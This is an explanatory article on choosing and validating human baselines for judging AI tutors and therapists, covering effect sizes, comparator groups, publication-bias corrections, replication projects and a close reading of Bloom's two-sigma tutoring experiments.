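# Choosing and validating human baselines for AI in care and teaching

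## What a human baseline is and how it is measured

A human baseline is the measured performance or effect of people doing a task, which researchers use to judge an AI system doing the same task. In education, it is usually the amount by which human tutors raise test scores. In psychotherapy, it may be the reduction in patients' symptoms under a human therapist, or expert ratings of the therapist's work. Any claim that an AI tutor, therapist or clinician matches people can be no more reliable than the baseline it uses.

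Limbic makes AI software for mental health care. Its *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* describes a study in the journal Nature Medicine and concludes that AI "can reach and exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance". In the study, 227 participants had live, unscripted therapy sessions. Some talked to a general-purpose language model such as GPT-4 or Claude, some to the same kind of model with Limbic's clinical reasoning software added, and some to a licensed human therapist who practises cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Twenty-two expert clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, without knowing which came from a person. The models with Limbic's software scored higher than the therapists.

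The human figure here is one group of therapists' average score on a rating scale, from sessions with study participants. "Highest levels of therapeutic performance" is a much stronger claim, since a licence shows that a therapist has met the requirements to practise, not that nobody does the job better. The score also covers only the session, so it doesn't measure whether the participant felt any better a month later.

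People often call a human baseline the gold standard, which can mean either the best available performer, such as an expert therapist, or the best available measure, such as a well-tested rating scale. The press release in City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* relies on both, comparing AI with licensed therapists and using "industry-standard" scoring. A baseline can be poor because the scale misses what matters in therapy, even if the therapists are excellent, or because the therapists were having a bad week, even if the scale is good.

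### Trials and effect sizes

For tutoring and therapy, the baseline is normally an effect, and measuring an effect requires a second group of people. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants by chance to the treatment or to a comparator, which may be nothing, an ordinary class, the usual services or a human expert. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment if it is larger than chance would explain. The size of the effect depends on which comparator they use.

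Tests and symptom questionnaires all have their own scales. To put results on a common footing, researchers divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores. The quotient is an effect size in SD. The What Works Clearinghouse, or WWC, a US government programme that reviews education research, uses a version with a small correction, Hedges' g:

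$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\times\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{SD_p}$$

$$SD_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)SD_1^2+(n_2-1)SD_2^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of the treated group and the comparison group, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in them, and $SD_p$ is the pooled standard deviation of scores within the two groups. The factor in brackets corrects for the fact that small samples tend to overstate the effect slightly. It is about 0.96 for 20 people in total and 0.99 for 80, so it rarely changes a conclusion.

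A worked example from the WWC shows how uncertain an effect estimate from a small study can be. In a reading study, 39 treated pupils average 59.12 points and 41 comparison pupils average 54.34. With a pooled SD of 11.94, g is 0.40 SD. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate might vary by chance, is 0.22. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.83, which means the data don't rule out zero effect. If the researchers had randomised eight whole classrooms instead of individual pupils, g would hardly change, but the standard error would rise to 0.37. Pupils in the same classroom tend to be similar, so each one adds less independent information.

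The size of an effect also depends on which SD a study divides by. Some studies use the SD of pupils' gains between a first and a second test, which is typically smaller than the SD of the scores themselves. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, the WWC's conversion formula turns an effect of 0.40 score SDs into 0.63 gain SDs. An AI tutor's published effect is therefore comparable with a human tutor's only if both use the same kind of SD.

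Percentiles make effect sizes easier to picture. If scores follow the bell curve, an effect of 0.16 SD would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 56th, 0.37 SD to the 64th, and 2.0 SD to the 98th. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* reports that 0.37 SD is the average effect Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found in 2020 across randomised studies of tutoring, and that 2.0 SD is the effect the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed for one-to-one tutoring in 1984. An effect of 0.16 SD is smaller than either, but a review by Matthew Kraft found that most educational interventions produce 0.1 SD or less.

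### Averages over many trials

An average like 0.37 comes from a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of results from separate studies. Most methods, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Chapter 10*, of the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, explain, are variations on a weighted average:

$$\text{pooled effect} = \frac{\sum Y_i W_i}{\sum W_i}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

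$Y_i$ is the effect in study $i$, and $SE_i$ is its standard error. More precise studies get more weight, so a trial with a standard error of 0.22 gets nearly three times the weight of one with 0.37.

That simple version suits studies that all estimate the same effect. Tutoring programmes and therapies vary too much for this, so analysts usually assume that the true effect differs from study to study, and estimate the average and spread of those effects. This is called a random-effects meta-analysis. Its confidence interval shows how precisely the analysts have estimated the average. Someone deciding whether to replace a particular tutoring programme with an AI wants to know what that programme is likely to achieve. The prediction interval is a better guide to this, because it gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar programme should fall.

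The prediction interval for the effect in a new setting can be much wider than the confidence interval for the average effect. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of seven randomised trials of steroids for nasal polyps. On average the steroids reduced symptoms by 0.51 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.96, so the average benefit looks secure. But the 95% prediction interval runs from a reduction of 1.60 SD to an increase of 0.58 SD, so in some settings the steroids might do nothing or make symptoms worse. Among 479 Cochrane meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and some variation between studies, 72.4% had a prediction interval that included no effect. The method requires a reasonable number of studies and a future setting that resembles the past ones. Even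 so, a human baseline that gives only a pooled average leaves out most of what a school or clinic needs to know, because it doesn't show how much the effect could vary between settings.

### What the other group gets

The weakest comparator appears to be no treatment. Researchers tell the comparison group that they will not receive treatment in the trial, then monitor them. This accounts for the passage of time, during which many people improve anyway, but it is easy to outperform. *Systematic review of control groups in nutrition education intervention research* notes that nearly all interventions do better than time alone.

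Researchers promise a waitlist control group that it will get the treatment after the study ends. A care-as-usual group gets whatever services people ordinarily get, which can be a lot or very little. In *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions*, Turner, Huntley and colleagues (2024) point out that usual care for the same condition differs between patients, practitioners and clinics, and changes over time. An active alternative is harder to beat because the comparison group gets another real treatment, or at least an activity that takes similar time and raises similar hopes. For a claim that an AI equals people, the most demanding comparator is a human expert doing the same job with the same kind of patient or pupil. It is also the only comparator that tests the claim directly.

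This ladder is a sensible guide to what a trial can establish, but measured effects do not always follow its order. In depression trials, patients on a waitlist seem to do worse than patients given no treatment. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos et al., 2021) compared control groups across 123 trials with 12,596 participants. The odds of a patient responding were about 1.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist, and 2.7 times as high with a dummy pill. One possible reason, given in *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies*, is that people who expect treatment later may put off getting better until it arrives.

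How care as usual affects a therapy's apparent benefit is less settled. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* summarises an earlier review by Mohr and colleagues, which put usual care with waitlists among the comparators that make a therapy look best. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) drew on 333 trials and found a clearly larger effect against waitlists (g = 0.95) than against care as usual (g = 0.63). The 2024 paper is probably the safer guide for depression, but "usual care" covers so much that the answer may well differ elsewhere.

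*Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis of group treatments for trauma, shows how much the comparator can change a result. The treatments had an effect of 0.89 SD compared with waitlists or minimal attention, 0.28 compared with usual care, and −0.12 compared with active alternatives. The last two did not differ reliably from zero. These comparisons come from different trials with somewhat different patients, so the comparator may not explain the whole drop. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.89 would misjudge what group therapy adds. Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) wrote in *The selection and design of control conditions* that results can depend as much on the choice of control as on the treatment.

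Makers of health software have mostly tested their products against less demanding controls. *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials* reviewed 14 randomised trials of digital treatments. About half used a waitlist or usual care, the other half used a sham version of the product, and only one trial included an active comparator.

### Which way the errors run

If the human baseline is too high, AI has to reach a target that people do not reach. An AI tutor that raised scores by 0.37 SD would match the average human tutoring programme in the 2020 meta-analysis, but its effect would be less than a fifth of the 2.0 SD that Bloom attributed to tutoring. Developers might then abandon a useful product or, more likely, promise gains that no tutor has delivered at scale.

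The opposite error is to set the baseline too low, which makes the AI look better than it should. This happens when a study compares the AI with the wrong people, such as generalists on a specialist's problem, or with people working under conditions that hold them back, such as clinicians without the reference works they would normally consult. The AI's score may be accurate in such a study, but outperforming these people in this set-up doesn't show that the AI is better than people in general.

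A weak comparator inflates the measured effect of whichever therapist is tested against it, so it can make an AI look either worse or better than it is relative to humans. Suppose an AI therapist achieves an effect of 0.70 SD against care as usual. It looks worse than human therapists if the baseline is the 0.95 from waitlist trials, but slightly better if the baseline is the 0.63 from trials that also used care as usual. If the AI is instead tested against a waitlist, as the therapy chatbot Therabot was, and the human figure comes from care-as-usual trials, the comparison favors the AI.

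Readers can correct for these errors only if they know who the people were and how they worked. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any important difference from the AI's test. Reporting elsewhere falls far short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports of benchmarks, the standard test sets used to score AI models, mostly for models that handle images. Only 49 reports gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people taking the test. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the people were slow, rushed or simply worse at the task, and this applies to therapy as much as to images.

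### Outcomes and ratings

Studies of AI in care and teaching also differ in what they measure. Some follow the learner or patient and record an outcome, such as a test score or a change in symptoms, as in the depression trials that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled. Others collect ratings of what the tutor or therapist said, as in the Limbic study, where clinicians scored conversations. That study is described as "randomised" and "double-blind". Both are real strengths, but they concern how the researchers assigned participants and hid the source of the transcripts, and they don't make the clinicians' ratings a measure of patient outcomes.

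Ratings are quicker and cheaper to collect than outcomes, and they can catch a harmful reply before it hurts a patient. Whether they can stand in for outcomes depends on their construct validity, which is how accurately they measure the broader ability they are meant to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that even a test with reasonable validity for people may rely on assumptions that do not hold for a machine. For example, a therapist who asks well-judged questions in a transcript has probably also been listening, remembering and adjusting over many weeks, but a language model may produce the same questions without having done so. A scale that predicted recovery under human therapists would therefore need to be tested again before anyone relied on it for an AI.

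Outcome studies have a different problem, because the treatment may involve both a human and an AI. Habicht and colleagues (2025), in another study with ties to Limbic, looked at an AI support tool that patients in England's National Health Service used alongside group therapy led by people. They judged it a promising way to improve both the results of care and patients' adherence to it. Unlike the transcript ratings, this study gives evidence about what happens to patients, but it cannot show how the same patients would have fared with the AI alone.

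## Statistical theory: why first estimates of an effect shrink

A human baseline often comes from an early study that found a large benefit. When other researchers repeat such a study with more people, they usually find a smaller benefit. Sometimes the original result was a fluke. Other times the effect is real but the first estimate was too high, which can happen even when the researchers did nothing wrong.

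### Selection on significance

Suppose a tutoring programme really does raise scores by 0.20 SD. A team tests it on 30 pupils and compares them with 30 others. The standard error of the estimated effect is roughly

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{1}{30}} \approx 0.26$$

By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if a treatment with no effect would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. The estimate therefore has to be at least about 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 0.51 SD in a trial of this size. So any significant benefit the team finds will be at least 2.5 times the true effect.

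If a thousand teams ran this trial, about 118 would find a significant benefit, and their estimates would average 0.63 SD, more than three times the true effect. About three would find significant harm. All thousand estimates together would average 0.20 SD, the true effect, so the trials themselves are unbiased. The effect looks exaggerated because people hear only about the 118 trials that found a significant benefit.

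Significant estimates from larger trials are inflated much less. With 400 pupils in each group, the standard error is 0.07 SD, and an estimate of 0.14 SD is large enough to be significant. About 81% of such trials would find a significant benefit, and their estimates would average 0.22 SD.

In practice, some null results are published. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), a meta-analysis of human tutoring, explains that others may not be, because researchers don't write them up or journals reject them. Researchers may also try different analyses until a result reaches statistical significance, which is known as p-hacking.

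*Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the strength of this filtering as a selection ratio, which is how many times more likely a significant result in the expected direction is to be published than any other result. If the ratio were five, the published trials in the example would average 0.34 SD, which is 70% too high, even though most of them would be null results.

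Picking the best of several results also inflates the estimate, even when every result is published. If ten tutoring programmes all have a true effect of 0.20 SD and each is tested on 60 pupils, the largest measured effect will be about 0.60 SD on average. A developer who uses the largest published effect of human tutoring as the target for an AI tutor is making this mistake.

### Samples that are too alike

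An effect size in SD also depends on how much the people in the study differ from one another. If tutoring adds 4 points to test scores and the SD is 20 points, the effect is 0.20 SD. If the researchers recruit only struggling pupils, whose scores have an SD of 10 points, the same 4-point gain is 0.40 SD.

Simpson (2017), in *The misdirection of public policy*, simulated trials in a year group split into four ability sets by an earlier test. The treatment added the same amount to every pupil's score. Trials with the whole year group gave effects of around 0.50 SD, but trials within the top or bottom set averaged about 0.65, and those within either middle set about 0.70.

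The inflation is larger when the earlier test predicts the outcome better. In the UK, mathematics scores at ages 14 and 16 correlate at about 0.85. Simpson calculates that, with this correlation, a trial in a middle set would overstate the whole-year effect by around 75%.

Studies of human tutoring are especially prone to this problem, because schools mostly give tutors to pupils who have fallen behind. Of the studies that Kraft and colleagues pooled, 89% evaluated programmes for low-performing pupils. An AI tutor tested on ordinary mixed classes could add just as many points and still appear much weaker, because its gain would be divided by a larger SD. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the gain by the SD of the whole population of pupils, if the test's publisher reports one. Kraft and colleagues suspect that small programmes choose more similar pupils than large ones do, which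 would partly explain why measured effects fall as programmes grow.

### Comparators, tests and the people running the trial

Weak comparators enlarge measured effects in education, just as they do in trials of therapy. Simpson cites a meta-analysis of early-years programmes in which the average effect was more than three times as large when the comparison children received little or nothing as when they received an alternative programme. Early trials tend to test whether a new treatment does anything, and later ones whether it improves on what people already get. The measured effect will therefore usually be smaller in the later trials, even if the treatment works as well as before.

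Narrow tests also tend to produce larger effect sizes. Suppose a programme teaches only algebra and adds 2 marks to each pupil's algebra score. That gain is 0.50 SD on an algebra test with an SD of 4 marks, but 0.17 SD on a general mathematics exam with an SD of 12 marks. Simpson found 14 education meta-analyses that clearly compared types of test. On average, effects were just under 40% larger on non-standard tests, which researchers often write themselves, than on standard ones. Tutoring trials follow the same pattern.

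Quadrupling the number of questions on a test can double the effect size if the answers are independent of one another, because a longer test measures each pupil more precisely.

New programmes also tend to come as a package. If pupils get a tutor, a new curriculum and an extra hour of mathematics a day, the trial measures their combined effect. If the tutor adds 0.20 SD and everything else adds 0.15, the estimated "effect of tutoring" will be 0.35, and a school that hires only the tutor will get a little over half of that. Kraft and colleagues included such packages in their meta-analysis when they judged tutoring to be a key element.

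Researcher allegiance, a team's attachment to the treatment it is testing, is harder to quantify. It often arises because team members invented the treatment. Such a team may choose a comparator that is easy to beat or a test that suits the treatment, which inflates the estimate. It may also train and supervise staff more closely than an ordinary school or clinic would. This can produce a real benefit that is lost when less committed people take over.

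### Correcting a pooled average

Statisticians have several ways of estimating what a meta-analysis would have found without publication bias. Many of these methods use a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimated effect against its precision. In an unbiased set of studies, the estimates from large studies should cluster together, with those from small studies scattered evenly on both sides. Publication bias removes small studies with low estimates, which makes the plot lopsided.

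Trim and fill is meant to correct a lopsided funnel plot. It removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side and finds the centre of what is left. It then puts the removed studies back, adds an invented mirror image of each, and averages everything. Li and Liu (2025), in *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model*, note that in simulations this method often finds "missing" studies when there was no bias. It can also correct too little, as in the simulations in *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026), where its results stayed close to the uncorrected average.

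PET-PEESE is a pair of regressions, with more weight on the more precise studies:

$$\text{PET: } Y_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i \qquad\qquad \text{PEESE: } Y_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i^2$$

$Y_i$ and $SE_i$ are again each study's effect and standard error. The slope $b_1$ measures how quickly effects rise as studies become less precise. The corrected estimate is $b_0$, the predicted effect for a study so large that its standard error is zero.

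The tutoring example shows why there are two versions. Suppose only significant benefits are published, and they average 0.63 SD in the small trials and 0.22 SD in the large ones. A PET line through those two points gives a corrected effect of 0.07 SD, while PEESE gives 0.19 and the true effect is 0.20. Analysts therefore tend to use PET to decide whether there is any effect, and PEESE to estimate its size. But in the *External anchors* simulations, PET was within about 0.01 of the truth in all three scenarios, while PEESE was almost 0.05 too high in two of them.

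Selection models estimate how much more likely significant results were to be published, then weight the other results more heavily to compensate. If significant results were five times as likely to be published, each of the other results counts five times, and the average in the example falls back from 0.34 to 0.20 SD.

The ratio is hard to estimate. Li and colleagues point out that analysts usually have to infer it from the same small set of studies they want to correct, so the estimate can be unstable. They instead assume a ratio based on evidence from many other meta-analyses.

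*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) tries a range of ratios and also a worst case, which pools only the results that were not significant in the expected direction. In the tutoring example, this would give 0.14 SD, which is too low but is a useful lower limit if selection on significance is the only problem.

These methods can disagree about the same data. In the COVID-19 paper, PET found that less precise studies reported significantly different effects, as expected under publication bias, but a selection model's test did not reject the hypothesis of no bias. Kraft and colleagues also found mixed evidence in their data on tutoring. Trim and fill found no publication bias, and there was little sign of results bunching just below the significance threshold. Yet the average effect was 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed studies and 0.22 SD in the rest. The studies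 without peer review were also more recent, and recent studies generally found smaller effects, so the gap doesn't prove that journals were filtering results. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the trim and fill result as evidence that there was no bias.

Research on AI tutoring has the same problem. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning, adjusts for publication bias by averaging across PET-PEESE and several selection models. The adjusted effect is 0.50 SD (95% interval 0.00 to 0.72), although the same analysis found weak evidence against publication bias. The main pooled effect fell by 0.05 SD when the latest version added five studies.

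### When small studies really do have larger effects

The main objection to these corrections, and to PET-PEESE in particular, is that small studies may have larger true effects. A team with 30 pupils can give each one an hour of individual tutoring every day, but a district with 3,000 usually can't. Researchers may also plan small trials because they expect a large effect, which takes fewer people to detect.

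Suppose researchers test an intensive programme with a true effect of 0.40 SD in trials with 30 pupils per group, and a cheaper programme with a true effect of 0.15 SD in trials with 400 per group. Every result is published, so there is no publication bias. PET would still give a corrected effect of about 0.06 SD, lower than either programme's true effect.

There is some evidence that larger tutoring programmes are less intensive. In the meta-analysis by Kraft and colleagues, larger programmes were less likely to be one-to-one. Those with at least 1,000 pupils planned about 27 hours of tutoring on average, compared with 39 hours in programmes for 100 to 399 pupils. But the smallest programmes planned only a moderate number of hours, so intensity does not fall steadily with size.

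Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* applied PET to a selected set of depression trials and found a steep slope of 2.23. When the analysis controlled for country, comparator and type of therapy, the slope fell to 1.10 and was no longer significant. About half of the apparent publication bias was therefore associated with differences between the studies. Researchers still disagree about how far to correct the pooled effect of psychotherapy.

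The right human baseline depends on what the AI will replace. If the AI will replace a large, inexpensive programme, the average from small intensive trials is too high, because it is either inflated or describes a service that the programme doesn't provide. If the AI will replace intensive one-to-one help, heavily reducing that average to correct for inflation could set the baseline too low and make the AI look better than it is.

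The corrections can be tested against new studies that are free of publication bias. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven matched 15 psychology meta-analyses with replications of the same effects that many laboratories had run to a plan registered in advance. According to Li and colleagues, the effects in the meta-analyses were on average nearly three times as large as in the replications, and trim and fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model all failed to reduce the difference meaningfully.

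Li and colleagues describe a milder case from research on infants. A meta-analysis of 34 studies had found that babies prefer the sing-song speech adults use with them over ordinary adult speech, with an effect of 0.67 SD. When 67 laboratories tested 2,329 infants, the effect was 0.35 SD. Correcting for an assumed level of publication bias improved Li and colleagues' forecasts of this and another multi-laboratory project. The intervals still missed more results than they should have, so such a correction is a poor substitute for a large new trial.

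### Large replication projects

Other projects have repeated individual studies instead of checking pooled averages. The best-known early example is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015). Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, using the original materials where they could and asking the original authors to review their plans. Of the 97 studies that originally had a positive result, 35 produced a significant result in the same direction when repeated. About 89 would have done so if all the original effects had been real and accurately estimated.

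The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications. For a comparison of two equal groups, those correlations correspond to differences of about 0.88 and 0.40 SD. In cognitive psychology, 21 of 42 findings replicated, compared with 14 of 55 in social psychology.

Later projects had somewhat better results. Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016) describes one in which 11 of 18 economics papers replicated, with effects averaging 66% of the originals. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large. Thirteen replicated, and the average effect was about half the original.

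The most recent results come from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Counting each paper once, 49.3% replicated with a significant result in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, or from about 0.52 to 0.20 SD.

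Those percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 different measures and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original study, which retains any bias in the original. The lowest came from asking whether the original effect fell within the replication's confidence interval, a test that a real but smaller effect will often fail.

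Education appears to have done relatively well, with about 8 of 13 papers replicating and the median correlation falling only from 0.15 to 0.11. Thirteen papers is too few to show that education research is more reliable. Most of the education replications also used existing datasets. Across all fields, effects shrank only from 0.13 to 0.10 in replications that used existing data, but from 0.28 to 0.11 in replications that collected new data.

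An average fall of half could mean that every effect is half as large as reported, or that half the effects are accurate and the others don't exist. Camerer and colleagues tried to separate the two by estimating how many of the original findings were true and how much those were exaggerated. They estimated that 67% were true, and that the true effects were 71% of their reported size. If the false findings had no effect, the average would be 0.67 × 0.71, or about 48% of the original, which is close to what they observed. Both explanations were therefore partly right, and halving every published effect would underestimate the real effects while still greatly overestimating the ones that don't exist.

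A failed replication also doesn't show whether the original finding was false or only exaggerated. Suppose a team reads that tutoring has an effect of 0.63 SD, the average significant result in the small trials above. It recruits 53 pupils per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the true effect is 0.20 SD, the chance of detecting it is only about 18%, so the replication will probably fail even though the tutoring works.

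The SCORE replications were much better protected against this, with a median 99.6% chance of detecting the original effect. But that figure also depends on the original effect size being right. Tyner and colleagues warn that a single failure does not prove the original claim wrong. When a small study fails to reproduce a large benefit from human tutors or therapists, its confidence interval is more informative than the label "failed" because it shows whether a smaller but still useful benefit remains possible.

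## Small experiments: Bloom's two-sigma tutoring result

In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, published an essay called "The 2 Sigma Problem". He claimed that tutoring raised pupils' achievement by two standard deviations, or two sigma. He concluded that most children could learn far more than they did in ordinary classes. No school system could afford a tutor for every child, so he challenged researchers to find cheaper methods that worked as well.

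People have used Bloom's 2.0 SD result as a human baseline for teaching software since he reported it. The experiments behind it were small but well designed. However, they measured the effect of much more than tutoring.

### Where the number came from

Bloom's essay includes a list of 20 teaching methods and other influences on learning, with tutoring at the top. He wrote that he had adapted the list from a paper that Herb Walberg, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, had published a month earlier. Education Next prints the two lists side by side, and they differ on tutoring. Walberg put its effect at 0.40 SD, and the largest effect on his list was 1.17 SD. Bloom kept the 0.40 but relabelled it "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", and he added a separate entry for "tutorial instruction" at 2.00 SD.

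That entry seems to have come from the dissertations of two of Bloom's PhD students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Bloom cited both but did not make them co-authors. By 2023 other scholars had cited his essay almost 5,000 times, but had cited the journal article from Anania's dissertation only 77 times. Most people who quote the two-sigma figure have probably never read a full description of the experiments. The essay's famous graph doesn't plot the experiments' data, because Bloom drew its smooth bell curves by hand to illustrate a two-sigma effect.

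### What the experiments tested

Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to one of three kinds of teaching. The younger pupils learned probability and the 8th graders learned cartography, topics the researchers chose because they were new to the pupils. The experiments lasted three weeks. According to No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading*, which draws on one of the dissertations, pupils had 11 lessons of 40 minutes and took the final test straight afterwards.

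One group had ordinary whole-class teaching. A second had mastery learning, in which a class takes a quiz at the end of each unit, and pupils who score below a set mark get extra help and a second quiz. The third group had tutors, who also used mastery learning.

| | Class teaching | Mastery learning | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who taught | Class teacher | Class teacher | Tutor, with one pupil or three |
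| Quiz after each unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feedback and a retest after a low score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special training for the instructor | No | No | Yes |
| Final test, compared with class teaching | | About 1.1 SD higher | About 2.0 SD higher |

Most of the tutoring was done in small groups. In a 2011 review quoted on the blog Isegoria, Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist who studies tutoring, counted six experiments in the two dissertations. In five of them, each tutor worked with three pupils at a time. Only Anania's third experiment used one-to-one tutoring, and its effect was 1.95 SD. According to No More Marking, the researchers used groups in two of the grades because they couldn't recruit enough tutors.

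The effects were close to 2.0 SD in all six experiments, so pupils taught in groups of three seem to have done about as well as pupils taught alone. This fits poorly with an essay about the unique power of one-to-one teaching. Bloom's own evidence also contained a partial answer to his problem, because a tutor who teaches three pupils at once costs a third as much per pupil.

The tutors were undergraduates studying education, not experts. Burke's tutors trained with the experimenter daily for a week before they began. A developer who attributes the two-sigma gain to master tutors is therefore mistaken about who the tutors were, as well as what the treatment was.

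### What the tutored pupils received besides a tutor

Paul von Hippel, who wrote the Education Next article, read both dissertations and listed the extras. The most important was probably the feedback and retesting. Pupils who missed the pass mark went back over the concepts they got wrong, then answered new questions on them, a second time if necessary. The class-taught pupils took the first quiz and moved on.

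Retesting also took time. Burke reported that tutored pupils got about an hour more teaching each week than the class-taught group. If the ordinary lessons followed the timetable No More Marking describes, they totalled a little over seven hours, so three extra hours would have been an increase of about 40%.

The tutors' training covered much of what researchers now recommend to any teacher. They learned to summarise often, give enough examples of each new concept, ask leading questions and praise progress. Anania and Burke didn't offer this training to the class teachers, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from having a tutor and how much from these teaching methods.

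Finally, the tutoring replaced class lessons altogether. Most school tutoring supplements lessons, and the 1982 meta-analysis by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found that tutoring was about 50% more effective when it replaced them. An after-school programme would probably not have matched these results, even with the same tutors.

### Dividing up the two sigmas

The mastery-learning group makes it possible to separate some of these ingredients. The gap between tutored and class-taught pupils is the sum of two smaller gaps:

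$$\underbrace{T - C}_{2.0} \;=\; \underbrace{(M - C)}_{1.1} \;+\; \underbrace{(T - M)}_{0.9}$$

$C$, $M$ and $T$ are the average final scores of the class-taught, mastery-learning and tutored groups, in SDs. Von Hippel attributes about 1.1 SD to testing and feedback and about 0.9 SD to tutoring. Other researchers have done the same subtraction with slightly different averages. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) divides the total into 1.2 and 0.8. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) starts from a total of 1.91 and gets 1.06 and 0.85.

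Neither effect is unusually large for this kind of test. Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found an average tutoring effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests, and meta-analyses of testing and feedback found effects of 0.73 to 0.96 SD. Bloom's result looks extraordinary mainly because it is the sum of two large effects, both credited to the tutor.

The 0.9 SD from this subtraction is what tutors added for pupils who were already getting feedback and retests. It equals the effect of tutoring alone only if tutoring works independently of the feedback and retests. A good tutor may correct mistakes as they happen, which would leave less for the retests to add, so tutoring without retests could have raised scores by more than 0.9 SD.

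Bloom wrote that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small", but Anania's data suggest otherwise. Her tutored pupils scored 11 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz in week one, 20 points higher in week two and 30 in week three. Some of that rise could be chance, because pupils who have to retake a quiz include some who were unlucky the first time, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 30 points. Kulik and Fletcher point out that neither Anania nor Burke tested tutoring by itself. To settle the matter, they would have needed a fourth group with tutors and no retests.

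According to VanLehn, tutored pupils had to score 90% to move on, while mastery-learning pupils needed only 80%, and this alone could account for the tutors' advantage. Von Hippel reports the pass marks differently, as 80% for tutored pupils in Anania's study and 90% in Burke's. The higher pass mark probably matters less than VanLehn suggests, because a meta-analysis of mastery learning cited by Olney and colleagues found that raising the mark from 80% to 90% had almost no effect.

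### What the experiments can support

Anania and Burke's studies are stronger than their critics sometimes admit. They assigned pupils at random, which many education researchers of the period did not, and they included a mastery-learning group, which lets later readers separate the effect of tutoring from that of mastery learning. David Wiley, co-founder of the courseware company Lumen Learning, praises the work in *In Pursuit of the Holy Grail* as a rigorous randomised experiment. Even No More Marking, whose article is otherwise scathing, accepts that the pupils improved by two sigmas on the tests they took.

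The figure is also unlikely to be a fluke of small samples. If each group had only 20 pupils, the standard error of an effect of 2.0 SD would be about 0.39, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 1.2 to 2.8. Even the lower end of that wide range is a very large effect, and the result came out close to 2.0 six times. The selection that matters here is Bloom's choice of evidence, because he knew of Walberg's average of 0.40 but built his argument on experiments whose conditions favoured a large effect.

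Those conditions included complete beginners, a small topic, and a test written to match it and given without delay. Beginners improve quickly. A pupil who knows nothing about probability can learn much of a three-week course on it, but cannot improve by two sigmas in that time on a general mathematics exam, which covers years of work.

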